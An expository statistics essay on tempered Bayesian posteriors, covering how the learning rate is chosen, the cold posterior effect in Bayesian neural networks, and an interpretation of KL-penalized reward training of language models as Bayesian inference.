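McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) asked how much η matters for predictions. In the normal example with a correct variance of 1, they give a formula for the average KL divergence between the true distribution and the prediction. With 100 observations, the divergence is 0.0052 at η = 1/4 and 0.0050 at both η = 1 and η = 4. Over this range, the posterior standard deviation of θ falls from 0.2 to 0.05, but the predictive variance falls only from 1.04 to 1.0025, because nearly all of it comes from noise in the new observation. With 10 observations, η still matters, and the divergence is 28% higher at η = 1/4 than at η = 1.

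They prove a general version under two main conditions. Small changes in θ must cause only small changes in the predictions, and the posterior must concentrate around the pseudo-true parameter. For any fixed range of exponents, all the predictive distributions then converge to that of the best candidate. This result also covers wrong models and posteriors built from a loss.

Predictions can be almost identical across values of η and still be bad. If the real variance is 4 and the model assumes 1, every η between 1/4 and 4 gives a predictive standard deviation close to 1, when it should be 2. Choosing η by the product score corrects this, but the resulting η is roughly 1/(3n), which is below any fixed range once n is large. The theorem also covers values of η that shrink with n, provided they don't shrink faster than log(n)/n. In coarsened posteriors, η shrinks faster than this and the posterior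 never concentrates, so predictions can still depend on η.

The result is consistent with Grünwald and van Ommen's regression, in which an exponent of about 0.4 greatly improved the predictions. With around 100 observations and 50 or more inputs, their posterior had not yet concentrated. Standard Bayes recovered once there were enough data, as one would expect from the theorem. McLatchie and colleagues also say that tempering can help in small samples.

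They also ran a regression that looks similar, with weak effects and half of the points drawn from a narrow distribution around zero, and found that η soon stopped mattering. But this regression had only five inputs and a fixed noise variance, and the inputs at the unusual points were not zero, so it lacked most of what caused the original failure. The sample size needed depends on how many parameters the model has and how hard they are to estimate, so 100 observations can be plenty for a mean but far too few for 50 coefficients.

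### What happens when the data choose η

If η has little effect on predictions, predictive performance is a poor guide for choosing η. Ray and colleagues simulated this with a regression on two inputs and 100 to 5,000 observations. In the misspecified version, the analyst left out a relevant third input, which raised the noise variance from the assumed 1 to 2.

Cross-validation by predictive density then chose values of the exponent η that shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n. This fits the calculation for the product score, where a tiny exponent widens predictions that are too narrow. When the model was correct, the same method chose an effectively infinite η about half the time. Choosing η by squared error on a single held-out set did so whether or not the model was correct. An infinite η puts the whole posterior on the best-fitting value and leaves no uncertainty about it.

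Ray and colleagues also prove guarantees for an η chosen from the same data that the posterior uses. The posterior still approaches a normal curve if η shrinks more slowly than 1/n, the threshold mentioned earlier for coarsening. For the posterior mean to be as good as the best-fitting value in large samples, η must shrink more slowly than 1/√n. With 10,000 observations, these thresholds are roughly exponents of 0.0001 and 0.01. The guarantees don't ensure correct coverage, because the width of the normal curve still depends on η.

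The choice of η made little difference to the estimates on 1988 wage data for 28,155 American men. In random subsamples of 5,000, cross-validation by predictive density always selected an infinite η, and SafeBayes nearly always selected one close to 1. The posterior means were stable across subsamples.

Zafar and Nicholls propose another rule, based on a posterior predictive check. The analyst draws θ from the tempered posterior, simulates a dataset from the model and compares its log-likelihood with that of the real data. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets that fit worse than the real one, and the rule picks the smallest η with a p-value of at least 0.10. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (Le, 2026) proves that this can't work for normal linear regression with a flat prior and a known noise variance, because the p-value is the same for every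 η. Tempering doesn't move the centre of the posterior, and each simulated dataset differs from the predictions of its own θ only by the model's ordinary noise.

In the example with the unknown mean, the check would reject every η if the real variance were 4. If the real variance were 1/4, the check would accept every η and the rule would pick the smallest available η, even though correct coverage requires η = 4.

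If the noise variance is unknown and has the standard vague prior, the p-value depends on η and the numbers of observations and coefficients, but not on the data. The rule therefore selects the same η whatever the data, usually the smallest on the list. In simulations with 80 observations and three coefficients, it selected η = 0.1. The resulting 90% prediction intervals contained 97% to 99% of outcomes and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from η = 1. Le's proof doesn't apply to informative priors or to other kinds of model, including the model of changing word meanings on which Zafar and Nicholls reported promising results.

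### Observations of the outcome that matters

All of these rules use observations to detect the model's errors, so they can correct only errors that the observations reveal. Suppose a coin is fair, but the record-keeper from the first section writes "heads" for one tail in five. The entries behave exactly like independent tosses of a coin with a 60% chance of heads. After 1,000 entries, variance matching and GPC would both choose an η close to 1, and the 95% interval would run from about 0.57 to 0.63. Such an interval would be reliable for the chance that the next entry is "heads", but would almost never contain the real coin's chance of heads, 0.5. Holding out some of the entries would not help, because the held-out entries would contain the same error.

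To choose η for the real coin, the analyst needs some correctly recorded tosses, just as tuning β for true reward takes labels of the true reward. With enough of them, the pooled score would be best at an η of about 0.02, so the 1,000 faulty entries would count as roughly two dozen. But correct tosses are also direct evidence about the coin. Lee and colleagues cite a result for combining old and new data: if the two have different true parameters, the exponent on the old data goes to zero as both datasets grow. The tosses needed to choose η well can therefore eventually make the faulty data unnecessary.

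## Cold posteriors in deep learning, where counting the evidence more heavily helps

Most of the reasons given so far for changing the exponent have been for lowering it. But researchers have more often found that neural networks predict better when the data count for more than Bayes' rule allows. They call this the cold posterior effect, and six years after naming it they still disagree about the cause.

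The parameters θ of a neural network are its weights, often hundreds of thousands of numbers or more. Ordinary training looks for one setting of the weights that fits well, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights in small steps, each based on a small batch of the data. A Bayesian analysis instead draws many settings from the posterior and averages their predictions. If the model and the prior are right and the computation is exact, no other temperature predicts better on average than T = 1. So when a lower temperature reliably predicts better, at least one of these conditions has failed, and researchers disagree about which.

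### The original experiments

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) studied two tasks. In the first, an image-recognition network, ResNet-20, sorted small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes, with 50,000 photographs for training and 10,000 for testing. In the second, a text network, CNN-LSTM, classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Every weight had a normal prior with mean zero and variance one.

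Their sampling method resembles ordinary training. Each step moves the weights towards a better fit and then adds random noise proportional to √T. If the steps are small enough, the weights visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. At T = 0 the noise disappears and the method is essentially SGD. Wenzel and colleagues averaged the predictions of 27 sampled networks for the photographs and 7 for the reviews.

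For the photographs, accuracy and log-loss improved clearly once T fell below 1/10 and stayed better down to 1/10,000. The average of the sampled networks predicted worse at T = 1 than a single network trained with SGD, which reached about 92% accuracy, but better at T = 1/10,000. For the reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

These are large departures from Bayes' rule. At a temperature of 0.1, every photograph counts as if it had appeared ten times. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian neural network that performed well at T = 1, and they traced the low temperature in a 2016 paper to a programming mistake.

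They also ruled out some simple explanations. On small networks, they generated data from the prior and the model, so that T = 1 had to be best, and their sampler gave that result. On the real tasks, the effect persisted across different batch sizes and in an extrapolation to infinitely many sampled networks. Larger networks also needed lower temperatures.

### Cooling the posterior or only the likelihood

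Wenzel and colleagues raised both the likelihood and the prior to the power 1/T, whereas the tempered posteriors in the earlier sections raise only the likelihood to a power. To see the difference, suppose a single weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and there is one observation of 2 with noise variance 1.

| Posterior | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 0.5 |
| Likelihood and prior to the power 10 (T = 0.1) | 1 | 0.05 |
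| Likelihood alone to the power 10 (η = 10) | 1.82 | 0.09 |

Cooling both the prior and the likelihood narrows the posterior around the same centre, while cooling only the likelihood also moves the centre towards the data. With a normal prior, adjusting the prior variance can make the two versions match, because raising the prior to the power 1/T just multiplies its variance by T, as Aitchison (2020) points out in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks*. Using η = 10 and a prior variance of 0.1 would therefore also give the middle row of the table.

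Researchers who fit an approximate posterior by optimization usually cool only the likelihood. They minimize J(q) from the first section with the KL penalty's weight, 1/η, set below one. Wenzel and colleagues list published weights from 1/2 down to 1/100,000. Below, T applies to both the likelihood and the prior unless otherwise noted.

### Data augmentation

Developers of image classifiers usually train on randomly altered copies of each picture, such as flipped or slightly shifted ones. Wenzel and colleagues used this technique, called data augmentation, for the photographs.

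*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) left it out and used a much more accurate sampler, which computes every step on the full dataset and rejects moves that would distort the result. On CIFAR-10 this took as much computation as 60 million passes through the data with SGD. At T = 1, the sampled networks had better accuracy and log-loss than SGD on both tasks, and also did better than an average of 50 separately trained networks. On the film reviews, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-loss of the temperatures tested, which ranged from 0.03 to 10.

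They then went back to the original sampler and switched augmentation on and off.

| CIFAR-10 training data | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Log-loss, T = 1 | Log-loss, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With augmentation | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Without augmentation | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.40 | 0.48 |

Cooling helped when the training data were augmented and hurt when they were not, so Izmailov and colleagues concluded that the effect is largely an artifact of augmentation. The film-review result was also fragile. Using the published code's default settings, they got 85.5% accuracy at T = 1, while the original paper had reported about 81%.

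But the best classifier in the table is the cooled one with augmentation, so anyone who wants good predictions will keep augmentation and will need to know why T = 1 does badly with it.

One possible reason is that standard augmentation does not use a genuine likelihood. The sampler averages the log-probability of the correct label over altered copies of an image, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities. Suppose a network choosing between "cat" and "dog" gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on one copy and 0.5 on another. The geometric means are 0.67 for "cat" and 0.22 for "dog", which add up to 0.89. If the network gave "cat" 0.7 on both copies, the total would be 1. The total therefore depends on the network's weights, so the update fails the test for ordinary Bayes from the section on loss functions.

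Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) fixed this in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*. They averaged either the probabilities, which in the example gives 0.7 and 0.3, or the network's raw scores before turning them into probabilities. With a fixed set of eight alterations they could compute the likelihood exactly, and with unlimited random alterations they used a close lower bound. The invalid likelihood can't be the whole explanation, because the cold posterior effect persisted in every version except one, which averaged the raw scores over the fixed set and performed far worse than the others.

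Nabarro and colleagues also found almost no cold posterior effect without augmentation, but they interpret this differently from Izmailov and colleagues. They argue that because augmentation improves predictions so much, the model that includes it is probably closer to the truth, and we can learn little from how the model without it behaves. This is a reasonable way to choose which model to study, but it doesn't explain why augmentation should matter so much once the likelihood is valid.

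Nabarro and colleagues dispute the popular answer that augmentation justifies a sharper posterior by supplying more data. They object that one person labelled the original picture once, and the copies inherit that label. The number of possible copies is also unlimited, so if each counted as a separate observation, the prior would lose all influence.

Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann (2022) account for this dependence in *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks*. Their simplest example is estimating a mean from normal observations with variance s. An analyst makes B copies of each observation, adds fresh noise with variance a to every copy, and then treats all the copies as independent. They prove that tempering the likelihood fixes this mistake completely at

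T = (a + Bs)/(a + s)

With s = 1, a = 0.25 and ten copies, T is 8.2, so the posterior is hot and the evidence is discounted. The copies have a correlation of 0.8, and the earlier formula for correlated readings gives the same answer, η = 1/(1 + 9 × 0.8) = 1/8.2.

It becomes a cold posterior if we count each picture as one observation, however many copies the network sees, as samplers for neural networks do. In the example, the ten copies should count as 10/8.2 = 1.22 observations instead of one, so the right exponent is 1.22 and the temperature is 0.82. The copies add no information about the mean, but each is noisier than the original, and a model with its noise level set for single copies gives their average too little weight, because most of the added noise cancels out in the average.

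By this calculation, the right temperature approaches the correlation between copies as their number grows. A temperature of 0.1 would require a correlation of only 0.1, so mild augmentation can't justify that much cooling in this example. In the regression version, the correlation is low when the labels contain little noise but the true function gives different answers for different copies. That could happen with well-labelled photographs, although the theory is only approximate in that case.

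The theory predicts that a network that responds the same way to all augmented copies of an image should need little cooling. Bachmann and colleagues tested this by training an ordinary ResNet-20 and a version designed to be largely insensitive to flips and quarter turns. Adding quarter turns to the augmentation substantially lowered the best temperature for the ordinary network but barely lowered it for the other. An even less sensitive network did almost as well without cooling as at its best temperature, until they also added random rotations of 10 degrees. The best temperature was the same whether they cooled the whole posterior or only the likelihood, which suggests that the prior was not the main problem here.

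### Curated labels

Aitchison proposes a different reason to count each picture more than once. The creators of image collections discard ambiguous pictures. CIFAR-10's creators told labellers that including a bad picture was worse than leaving out a good one, and then checked every label. The creators of ImageNet, a larger collection, required several people to agree on each label.

Suppose S people label each picture independently, and the picture stays in the collection only if all of them agree. Let p(y) be the probability that the network, with weights θ, gives to one person choosing label y. The probability that all S people choose y is then

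p(y) × p(y) × … × p(y) = p(y)^S

This is the correct likelihood for a picture in the collection with label y. An analyst who uses p(y) treats the label as one person's opinion when it is the unanimous opinion of S people. Raising p(y) to the power η = S corrects this.

People's agreement on a picture's label is itself evidence about the weights. We should therefore use the joint probability of the label and the agreement, rather than the probability of the label given agreement, even though we see only pictures on which people agreed. For example, suppose three labellers agree that a picture is a "cat", and the only alternative is "dog". One network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6.

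| | Confident network | Hesitant network | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that all three agree | 0.730 | 0.280 | 2.61 |
| Probability of "cat" if they agree | 0.999 | 0.771 | 1.29 |
| Probability that all three say "cat" | 0.729 | 0.216 | 3.38 |

Most of the evidence for the confident network comes from people agreeing at all. The last ratio is the cube of 0.9/0.6.

The match with cold posteriors is only approximate. The full likelihood also includes a term, 1 − Σ p(y)^S, for each discarded picture, which can't be computed without knowing what the picture was. If the test pictures are curated too, predictions should be conditional on agreement, but standard practice uses p(y). In simulations with curated training and test data, Aitchison found that the best temperature for the likelihood fell as S rose, but only roughly as 1/S. When the test data included the ambiguous cases and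 these were scored correctly, the best temperature stayed around one. Some of the benefit of cooling therefore comes from testing on the same kind of easy pictures used in training.

Aitchison ran a more realistic test with Galaxy Zoo 2, in which about 50 volunteers classified each galaxy image. Aitchison made one dataset from the 12,500 images with the most agreement and another from 12,500 random ones, and trained on 2,500 images from each. Cooling changed the test error and the log-loss by a factor of about three on the curated images, but by only about 20% on the random ones. Both experiments used rotated copies of the images, so augmentation can't explain the difference.

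In another test, Aitchison trained networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, each labeled by about 50 people. Cooling helped a great deal when training used one label per picture, but much less when it used all 50. This fits the theory, but as Aitchison acknowledges, using 50 labels strengthens the likelihood much as cooling does. The result would look similar if the likelihood were too weak for some other reason.

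Curation alone can't explain the CIFAR-10 results of Izmailov and colleagues. The images had the same curated labels with and without data augmentation, but cooling the posterior helped only when augmentation was used.

### Labels cleaner than the model expects

Curation is one way to get labels with little noise, but the same problem arises whenever a model assumes more noise than the data contain. The earlier example of the coin that never landed heads had this problem, and a network can likewise be underconfident about labels that are almost never wrong.

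Aitchison credits Adlam, Snoek and Smith, in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2020), with raising this possibility at the same time. They suggested that Bayesian neural networks overestimate the noise in benchmark labels. They thought cooling might better express an analyst's real prior beliefs but did not correspond to exact inference. In *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022), Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues replaced the usual model of labels with one that lets the analyst set the noise level directly. Without any tempering, the new model performed as well as cooling or better.

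A little algebra shows what cooling does to a classifier. Write the cooled likelihood of a label y as

p(y)^(1/T) = [p(y)^(1/T) / Σ p(k)^(1/T)] × Σ p(k)^(1/T)

where the sums run over all the classes k. The part in square brackets is a genuine likelihood, with more confident predictions than the original. The remaining factor does not involve the label. It depends only on the picture and the weights, and it is largest when the network is sure of its answer. For two classes and T = 0.5, it is 0.5 for a network that is undecided and 0.98 for one that is 99% sure. It therefore works like a prior that favours confident networks, whether or not their answers are right.

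Zhang (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in the thesis *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, that tempered posteriors are valid Bayesian posteriors for other combinations of likelihood and prior. But the new prior has one factor for each training picture, so it changes whenever the analyst adds a picture, and nobody could have held it as a belief beforehand. This agrees with the earlier theorem that a tempered update with a fixed prior is generally not ordinary Bayes. It also shows why a change of likelihood alone is not enough to reproduce a cold posterior. Wilson and Izmailov had claimed in 2020 that it was enough, which Wenzel and colleagues denied.

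One can also explicitly choose a prior that favors confident networks. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (Marek, Paige and Izmailov, 2024) did this and came close to the performance of a cold posterior. Even two papers that share two authors classify this kind of explanation differently. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) lists the paper by Kapoor and colleagues under wrong priors, while *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) lists it under wrong likelihoods. The algebra suggests that both descriptions are defensible.

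### Priors on the weights

The usual prior only makes each weight likely to be near zero, and it is hard to see what this implies about predictions. Wenzel and colleagues drew networks from their prior and applied them to the CIFAR-10 pictures. Each network put most of the pictures into a few classes, regardless of what they showed. This is not a plausible assumption about photographs, so the prior is poor. But changing its variance did not remove the cold posterior effect.

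Changing the shape of the prior has had mixed results. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2022), Fortuin and colleagues found that heavy-tailed priors, which allow occasional large weights, improved predictions and weakened the cold posterior effect in some networks. They also tested a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a prior under which neighbouring weights in an image filter tend to be similar. Nabarro and colleagues report that this prior improved predictions but made the effect larger. The size of the effect is therefore a poor measure of how good a prior is.

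Izmailov and colleagues found with their accurate sampler that the prior made little difference on the film reviews. At T = 1, three shapes of prior gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9%. A wide range of prior variances also worked well, although very small variances hurt performance.

### Underfitting

Zhang argues that a wrong model or prior produces the cold posterior effect only when the standard posterior underfits, meaning that it fits the training data too loosely. The reason is easiest to see when the temperature applies only to the likelihood. Let L(θ) be the total log-loss on the training data and let E_η and Var_η be the average and the variance over the tempered posterior. Differentiating the average gives

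d E_η[L] / dη = −Var_η[L]

A variance is never negative, so raising η either improves the sampled networks' average fit to the training data or leaves it unchanged. If a small rise in η also improves predictions on new data, the standard posterior could have fit the training data more closely and predicted new data better.

In Grünwald and van Ommen's regression, the posterior overfitted by spreading over curves that followed the noise. Fitting the training data more closely would have made this worse, so they lowered η. When a network's predictions are overly cautious, its posterior underfits instead.

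A model can underfit because it assumes too much label noise, because its prior favours useless networks, or because it gives too little weight to augmented images. Zhang's result narrows down when any of these problems can produce a cold posterior effect, but anyone repairing the model still has to find out which one is responsible.

### Errors in the computation

Everything so far assumes that the sampler draws from the intended posterior. This is impractical for most networks, so analysts use approximations that need less computation. A common one is mean-field variational inference, which gives each weight an independent normal distribution and looks for the best match to the posterior under these restrictions.

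Statisticians have long known that this method understates the uncertainty about the weights. Odgers and colleagues show that it can still overstate the uncertainty of predictions. They study linear regression with the correct model and prior, where they can calculate the exact posterior. If all weights have the same prior variance, the mean-field predictions for inputs like those in the training data are on average at least as uncertain as the exact ones.

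For example, suppose the prior variance of each weight is 1 and all the training inputs lie along the direction in which every coordinate is equal. Together, these inputs reduce the variance of predictions in that direction from 1 to 1/101. They give a lot of information about the sum of the weights but none about their differences. The exact posterior therefore has strong negative correlations, so if one weight is higher, others must be lower. The mean-field approximation has no correlations, so it has to spread the information about the sum over all the individual weights.

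| Number of weights | Mean-field variance | Exact variance, familiar inputs | T that matches it | Exact variance, unfamiliar inputs | T that matches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.0099 | 0.50 | 1 | 51 |
| 1,024 | 0.911 | 0.0099 | 0.011 | 1 | 1.1 |

Here familiar inputs lie along the training direction, unfamiliar ones are at right angles to it, and all have length one. With 1,024 weights, the mean-field predictions are almost as uncertain as if there had been no data. A temperature of T multiplies the mean-field variances by T and leaves the average prediction unchanged, so T = 0.011 makes the predictions for familiar inputs match the exact ones. For unfamiliar inputs, the mean-field approximation is too confident, so matching the exact predictions requires a temperature above one.

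Odgers and colleagues found this pattern in simulations with 2 and 1,024 weights, and a similar one in regressions on real data. The approximation came closest to the exact posterior at a temperature below one for ordinary test data, and at a higher temperature, often above one, for unusual inputs. They also trained two small neural networks on the same curve, and the one with more weights gave much wider intervals around the data. They present this last result only as preliminary evidence that the mechanism extends beyond linear models.

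Cheng and colleagues compared seven approximations on real images. Two were mean-field methods, and a third was the Laplace approximation, which fits a normal curve around the best single network. The other four train a group of networks while pushing their weights or their predictions apart. They tested each method with four priors on three image collections, including CIFAR-10, without augmentation, and lowered the temperature in steps from 1 to one ten-millionth.

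The results depended on the method and barely on the prior. Cooling helped the mean-field methods a great deal and had mixed effects on the Laplace approximation. It made little difference to groups of networks with different weights, and slightly more to groups with different predictions. These groups performed best overall and often matched or beat SGD, while the mean-field methods did worst even at their best temperatures.

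Since the methods shared the same data, model and priors, the differences between them must come from the computation. This is good evidence that approximation errors can produce a cold posterior effect even without augmentation. The experiment doesn't show how the exact posterior would behave, and it tried no temperatures above one, so it could not detect a best temperature there. Cheng and colleagues also kept the width of each prior fixed, so the result does not mean that priors are unimportant in general. They recommend choosing the method first, then tuning the temperature on held-out data, and only then trying different simple priors.

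### What counts as better

The best temperature also depends on the measure of success. In the original experiments, cooling improved accuracy, log-loss and calibration (the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies). On the film reviews, Izmailov and colleagues found that colder posteriors had slightly better calibration but worse accuracy than T = 1. By contrast, Pitas and Arbel found in *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors* (2024) that, with the Laplace approximation, the coldest temperature often gave the best accuracy, and when a warmer one improved calibration, it reduced accuracy.

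Unusual test data can also change which temperature works best. Izmailov and colleagues trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and then added random noise to the test images. At T = 1, the accuracy of networks sampled from a nearly exact posterior fell much faster than that of networks trained with SGD, and cooling to T = 1/1,000 closed the gap. In the regressions of Odgers and colleagues, higher temperatures worked better for unusual inputs. These results are compatible because Odgers and colleagues were trying to reproduce the exact posterior, whereas in the digit experiment the nearly exact posterior itself led to poor accuracy on noisy images.

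### Which way to move the exponent

Knowing that a model is misspecified is not enough to decide whether to raise or lower the exponent. Grünwald and van Ommen's regression needs an exponent below one, but the exponent should be above one for a classifier that treats a unanimous label as one person's opinion. The exponent should fall if the model overstates how informative the data are and rise if the model understates it, as in the earlier example with exaggerated noise.

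Aitchison showed this dependence within a single experiment by replacing some of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones while keeping the network and images the same. Cooling the likelihood helped when the labels were clean. As the share of random labels grew, the benefit shrank and then reversed, and cold posteriors predicted worse than those at temperatures near one.

Approximate inference can also make a low temperature work best. In the example with 1,024 weights, the best temperature for familiar inputs was about 0.01, even though the model and the prior were exactly right. A good result at a low temperature may therefore reflect a weak likelihood, a poor prior or an inaccurate computation. A temperature that compensates for one inference method's errors can also be wrong for another method. Aitchison advises caution when a network needs a lot of cooling, because the prior or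 the computation may have a fault that the analyst should fix directly.

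## Reading a reward-optimized policy as a tempered posterior

In a statistical model, the standard exponent under Bayes' rule is one, and statisticians disagree about when to depart from it. A language model trained on a reward also has an exponent, β. Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is Bayesian inference, rather than just sharing its formula. If they are right, the statistical reasons for tempering might apply directly to rewards.

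### The argument from collapse

Korbak and colleagues first consider training without a KL penalty, where maximizing the average reward puts all the probability on the highest-scoring output, or on several if they tie. A blog version of the paper, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, gives an example from earlier work in which a model earned a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. Repeating the word earned nothing extra, but the trained model repeated it as often as it could. All texts that mention Paris earn the same reward, so the objective alone can't explain the repetition, and the training process must have contributed.

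Korbak and colleagues treat collapse as a separate problem from a wrong reward. Even if the reward were perfect and one text were the best, they would not want a language model that produces only that text. They see the model as a description of a range of texts, and reward maximization eliminates that range.

The KL penalty prevents this, because it makes the exponential policy from the first section optimal. Korbak and colleagues read that policy as a posterior, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. Training is then variational inference, because maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing the KL divergence of the trained policy from this posterior. They also cite a method that fits a policy to a target distribution by minimizing the divergence in the opposite direction. This method isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning but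 works about as well, whereas reinforcement learning without the penalty degenerates. They conclude that the standard recipe succeeds because it matches a distribution rather than because it maximizes reward.

This evidence supports having a target distribution, but it doesn't show that the target is a belief. Several replies to the blog post also dispute that a spread-out target is desirable at all. One commenter argues that the best action is usually not random, and that staying close to the original model is "more of a hack". On this view, a developer who wants ten varied answers should reward variety. Another commenter values the penalty as protection against Goodhart's law, because they doubt that people will ever give reliable feedback on complex tasks. Korbak replies that it depends on whether one wants a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts, which is much like the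 earlier distinction between decision posteriors and belief posteriors.

### The correspondence term by term

| Tempered or Gibbs posterior | Reward-optimized policy | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate parameter θ | Output y | Same position in the formula |
| Prior | Reference policy | Same position |
| Observed data | An assumed event, such as "the output is good" | Loosely |
| Loss ℓ(θ) | Minus the reward, −r(y) | Same position |
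| Learning rate η | Inverse temperature β | Same position, but the unit may differ |
| Sample size n | None in a single round of training | Poorly |
| Posterior | Best policy under the KL penalty | Same formula |

Several works from 2026 restate the top and bottom of this table. Fan calls the exponentiated reward a pseudo-likelihood and uses the same formula whether the scores come from human preferences or automatic checks of correctness. *GIFT* (2026) describes the best policy as a Gibbs distribution with an inverse temperature on the reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the reference policy as both a language prior and a trust region. These roles differ, because a prior expresses what is plausible, while a trust region limits how far the policy should move from the reference.

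The restatements add little evidence for the Bayesian reading, because they all rest on the same algebra. Dymetman traces the exponential form to control theory work from 2005 and 2007, and finds that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

### What the policy is conditioned on

Bayes' rule needs an event to condition on. In their appendix, Korbak and colleagues use the event that an output y is "optimal", which they assign probability exp(r(y)). Rewards must therefore be zero or less, since a probability can't exceed one. If r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, the policy with β = 1 is exactly the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

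Any reward with a maximum can be put in this form by subtracting the maximum. In the first section's example, the plain, good and padded answers had proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2, which become −2, −1 and 0. These correspond to a judge who approves plain answers 14% of the time, good ones 37% of the time and padded ones always. The judge approves 21% of the reference model's answers. The approved answers are about 45% plain, 50% good and 5% padded, which is the distribution of the policy with β = 1. For β = 2, two such judges must independently approve each answer, much like the unanimous labellers in Aitchison's account of cold posteriors.

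So conditioning is a legitimate reading, and the theorem on when a loss-based update is Bayesian doesn't rule it out, because "not approved" takes up the remaining probability. But the reward doesn't determine which event is being conditioned on. If we subtract another 3 points from every score, the judge approves only 1% of answers, but the mix of approved answers stays the same.

A more serious difference from statistics is that nobody has observed the approval, whereas the bookmaker in the earlier example had seen the rain. Developers condition on an answer being good because they want it to be good, so the resulting probabilities describe what approved answers would look like rather than how likely each answer is to be the best one.

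Conditioning can also be more literal. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024), a thesis that develops the Bayesian view, describes training a model from the start to imitate internet text conditional on scores for how well the text fits human preferences. The scores are for existing texts, so the model learns an ordinary conditional distribution. Korbak reports that this gave better alignment and more robustness to adversarial prompts than the other pretraining objectives tested.

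The inference reading also doesn't account for exploration when an agent acts repeatedly. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, point out that such an agent must consider how its actions affect what it will observe later. It might try an unfamiliar action just to learn its reward, but conditioning on success with the current scores gives it no reason to do so.

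### What plays the role of sample size

Each new observation adds a term to the log-likelihood, so the posterior usually sharpens as data arrive. A reward, by contrast, is one number per answer. More preference data can make it more accurate, but there is no reason for it to get larger.

The usual formula for fitting a reward to pairwise choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

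The difference in reward is therefore the log-odds that a rater prefers A. Suppose raters prefer A in 70 of 100 comparisons instead of 7 of 10. With a flat prior, the probability that A is the majority's choice rises from 89% to more than 99.99%. But the fitted difference in reward is log(7/3), or 0.85, in both cases, so at β = 1 the policy still multiplies the reference odds of A against B by 7/3. The policy would continue to spread probability over both answers even if there were no doubt about which was better.

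Answer length doesn't act as a sample size either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward usually arrives once, at the end of an answer, while the KL penalty accumulates over its tokens, the small pieces of text a model produces one by one. If a policy makes each of an answer's 500 tokens 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 145 times more likely. At β = 1, that requires a reward about 5 points higher than that of an answer whose probability stays the same.

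The closest counterpart to n is the number of rounds of repeated selection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies image generators that offer several pictures, from which a user picks one. Developers then train the next model on the picks. Suppose the user chooses among K pictures with probabilities proportional to exp(r). When K is very large, each kind of picture's share of the options is close to its probability under the model, so the picks follow ref × exp(r). This is the policy with β = 1. Repeating this for t rounds gives β = t, just as t independent observations would multiply the prior by t likelihoods.

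Each round has a weaker effect when there are few options. In the three-answer example, one round of choosing between two answers raises the share of padded answers from 1% to 1.7%, compared with 4.7% when the number of options is unlimited. Ferbach and colleagues show that a round with K options can make an output at most K times as likely.

But every round applies the same preferences. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the process converges on the highest-scoring outputs that the first model could produce, and in their experiments it amplified biases in the reward. If people like padding, further rounds produce more padding, much as more entries from the record-keeper who wrote "heads" for tails led to the wrong coin.

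The taste may also change over time. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, analyse a model in which users gradually come to prefer what the generator shows them. If developers train only on the outputs users pick, an output with a large enough initial lead can displace all the others, and which output wins can depend on the starting point. Mixing in enough reference data at every round leads to the same stable outcome from any starting point. When preferences drift, the rounds are not independent evidence about a fixed quantity, so the comparison with n no longer holds.

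### Whether a reward has a natural unit

As the first section noted, β = 1 has no fixed meaning for a hand-written reward, because such a reward has no natural unit. A Bradley–Terry reward does have one, because the comparisons determine its scale. A difference of 1 predicts that 73% of choices will favour the higher-scoring answer, while a difference of 10 predicts 99.995%. The result on repeated selection then shows that β = 1 gives the distribution of answers a rater would pick from a very large sample of the reference model's answers, if the rater chose as noisily as in the pairwise comparisons.

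Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues (2024), in *BRAIn*, derive the same exponent in a different way. They assume that an answer's Bradley–Terry strength, exp(r), is proportional to its probability of being good, and then condition on its being good. If they divide the rewards by a temperature when fitting the comparisons, the same temperature appears in the policy, so β is always one when rewards are measured in log-odds. In practice, it is easy to depart from this value without intending to. In their experiments, they average log-probabilities over tokens instead of adding them, which would make the effective β 50 times larger if all answers had 50 tokens.

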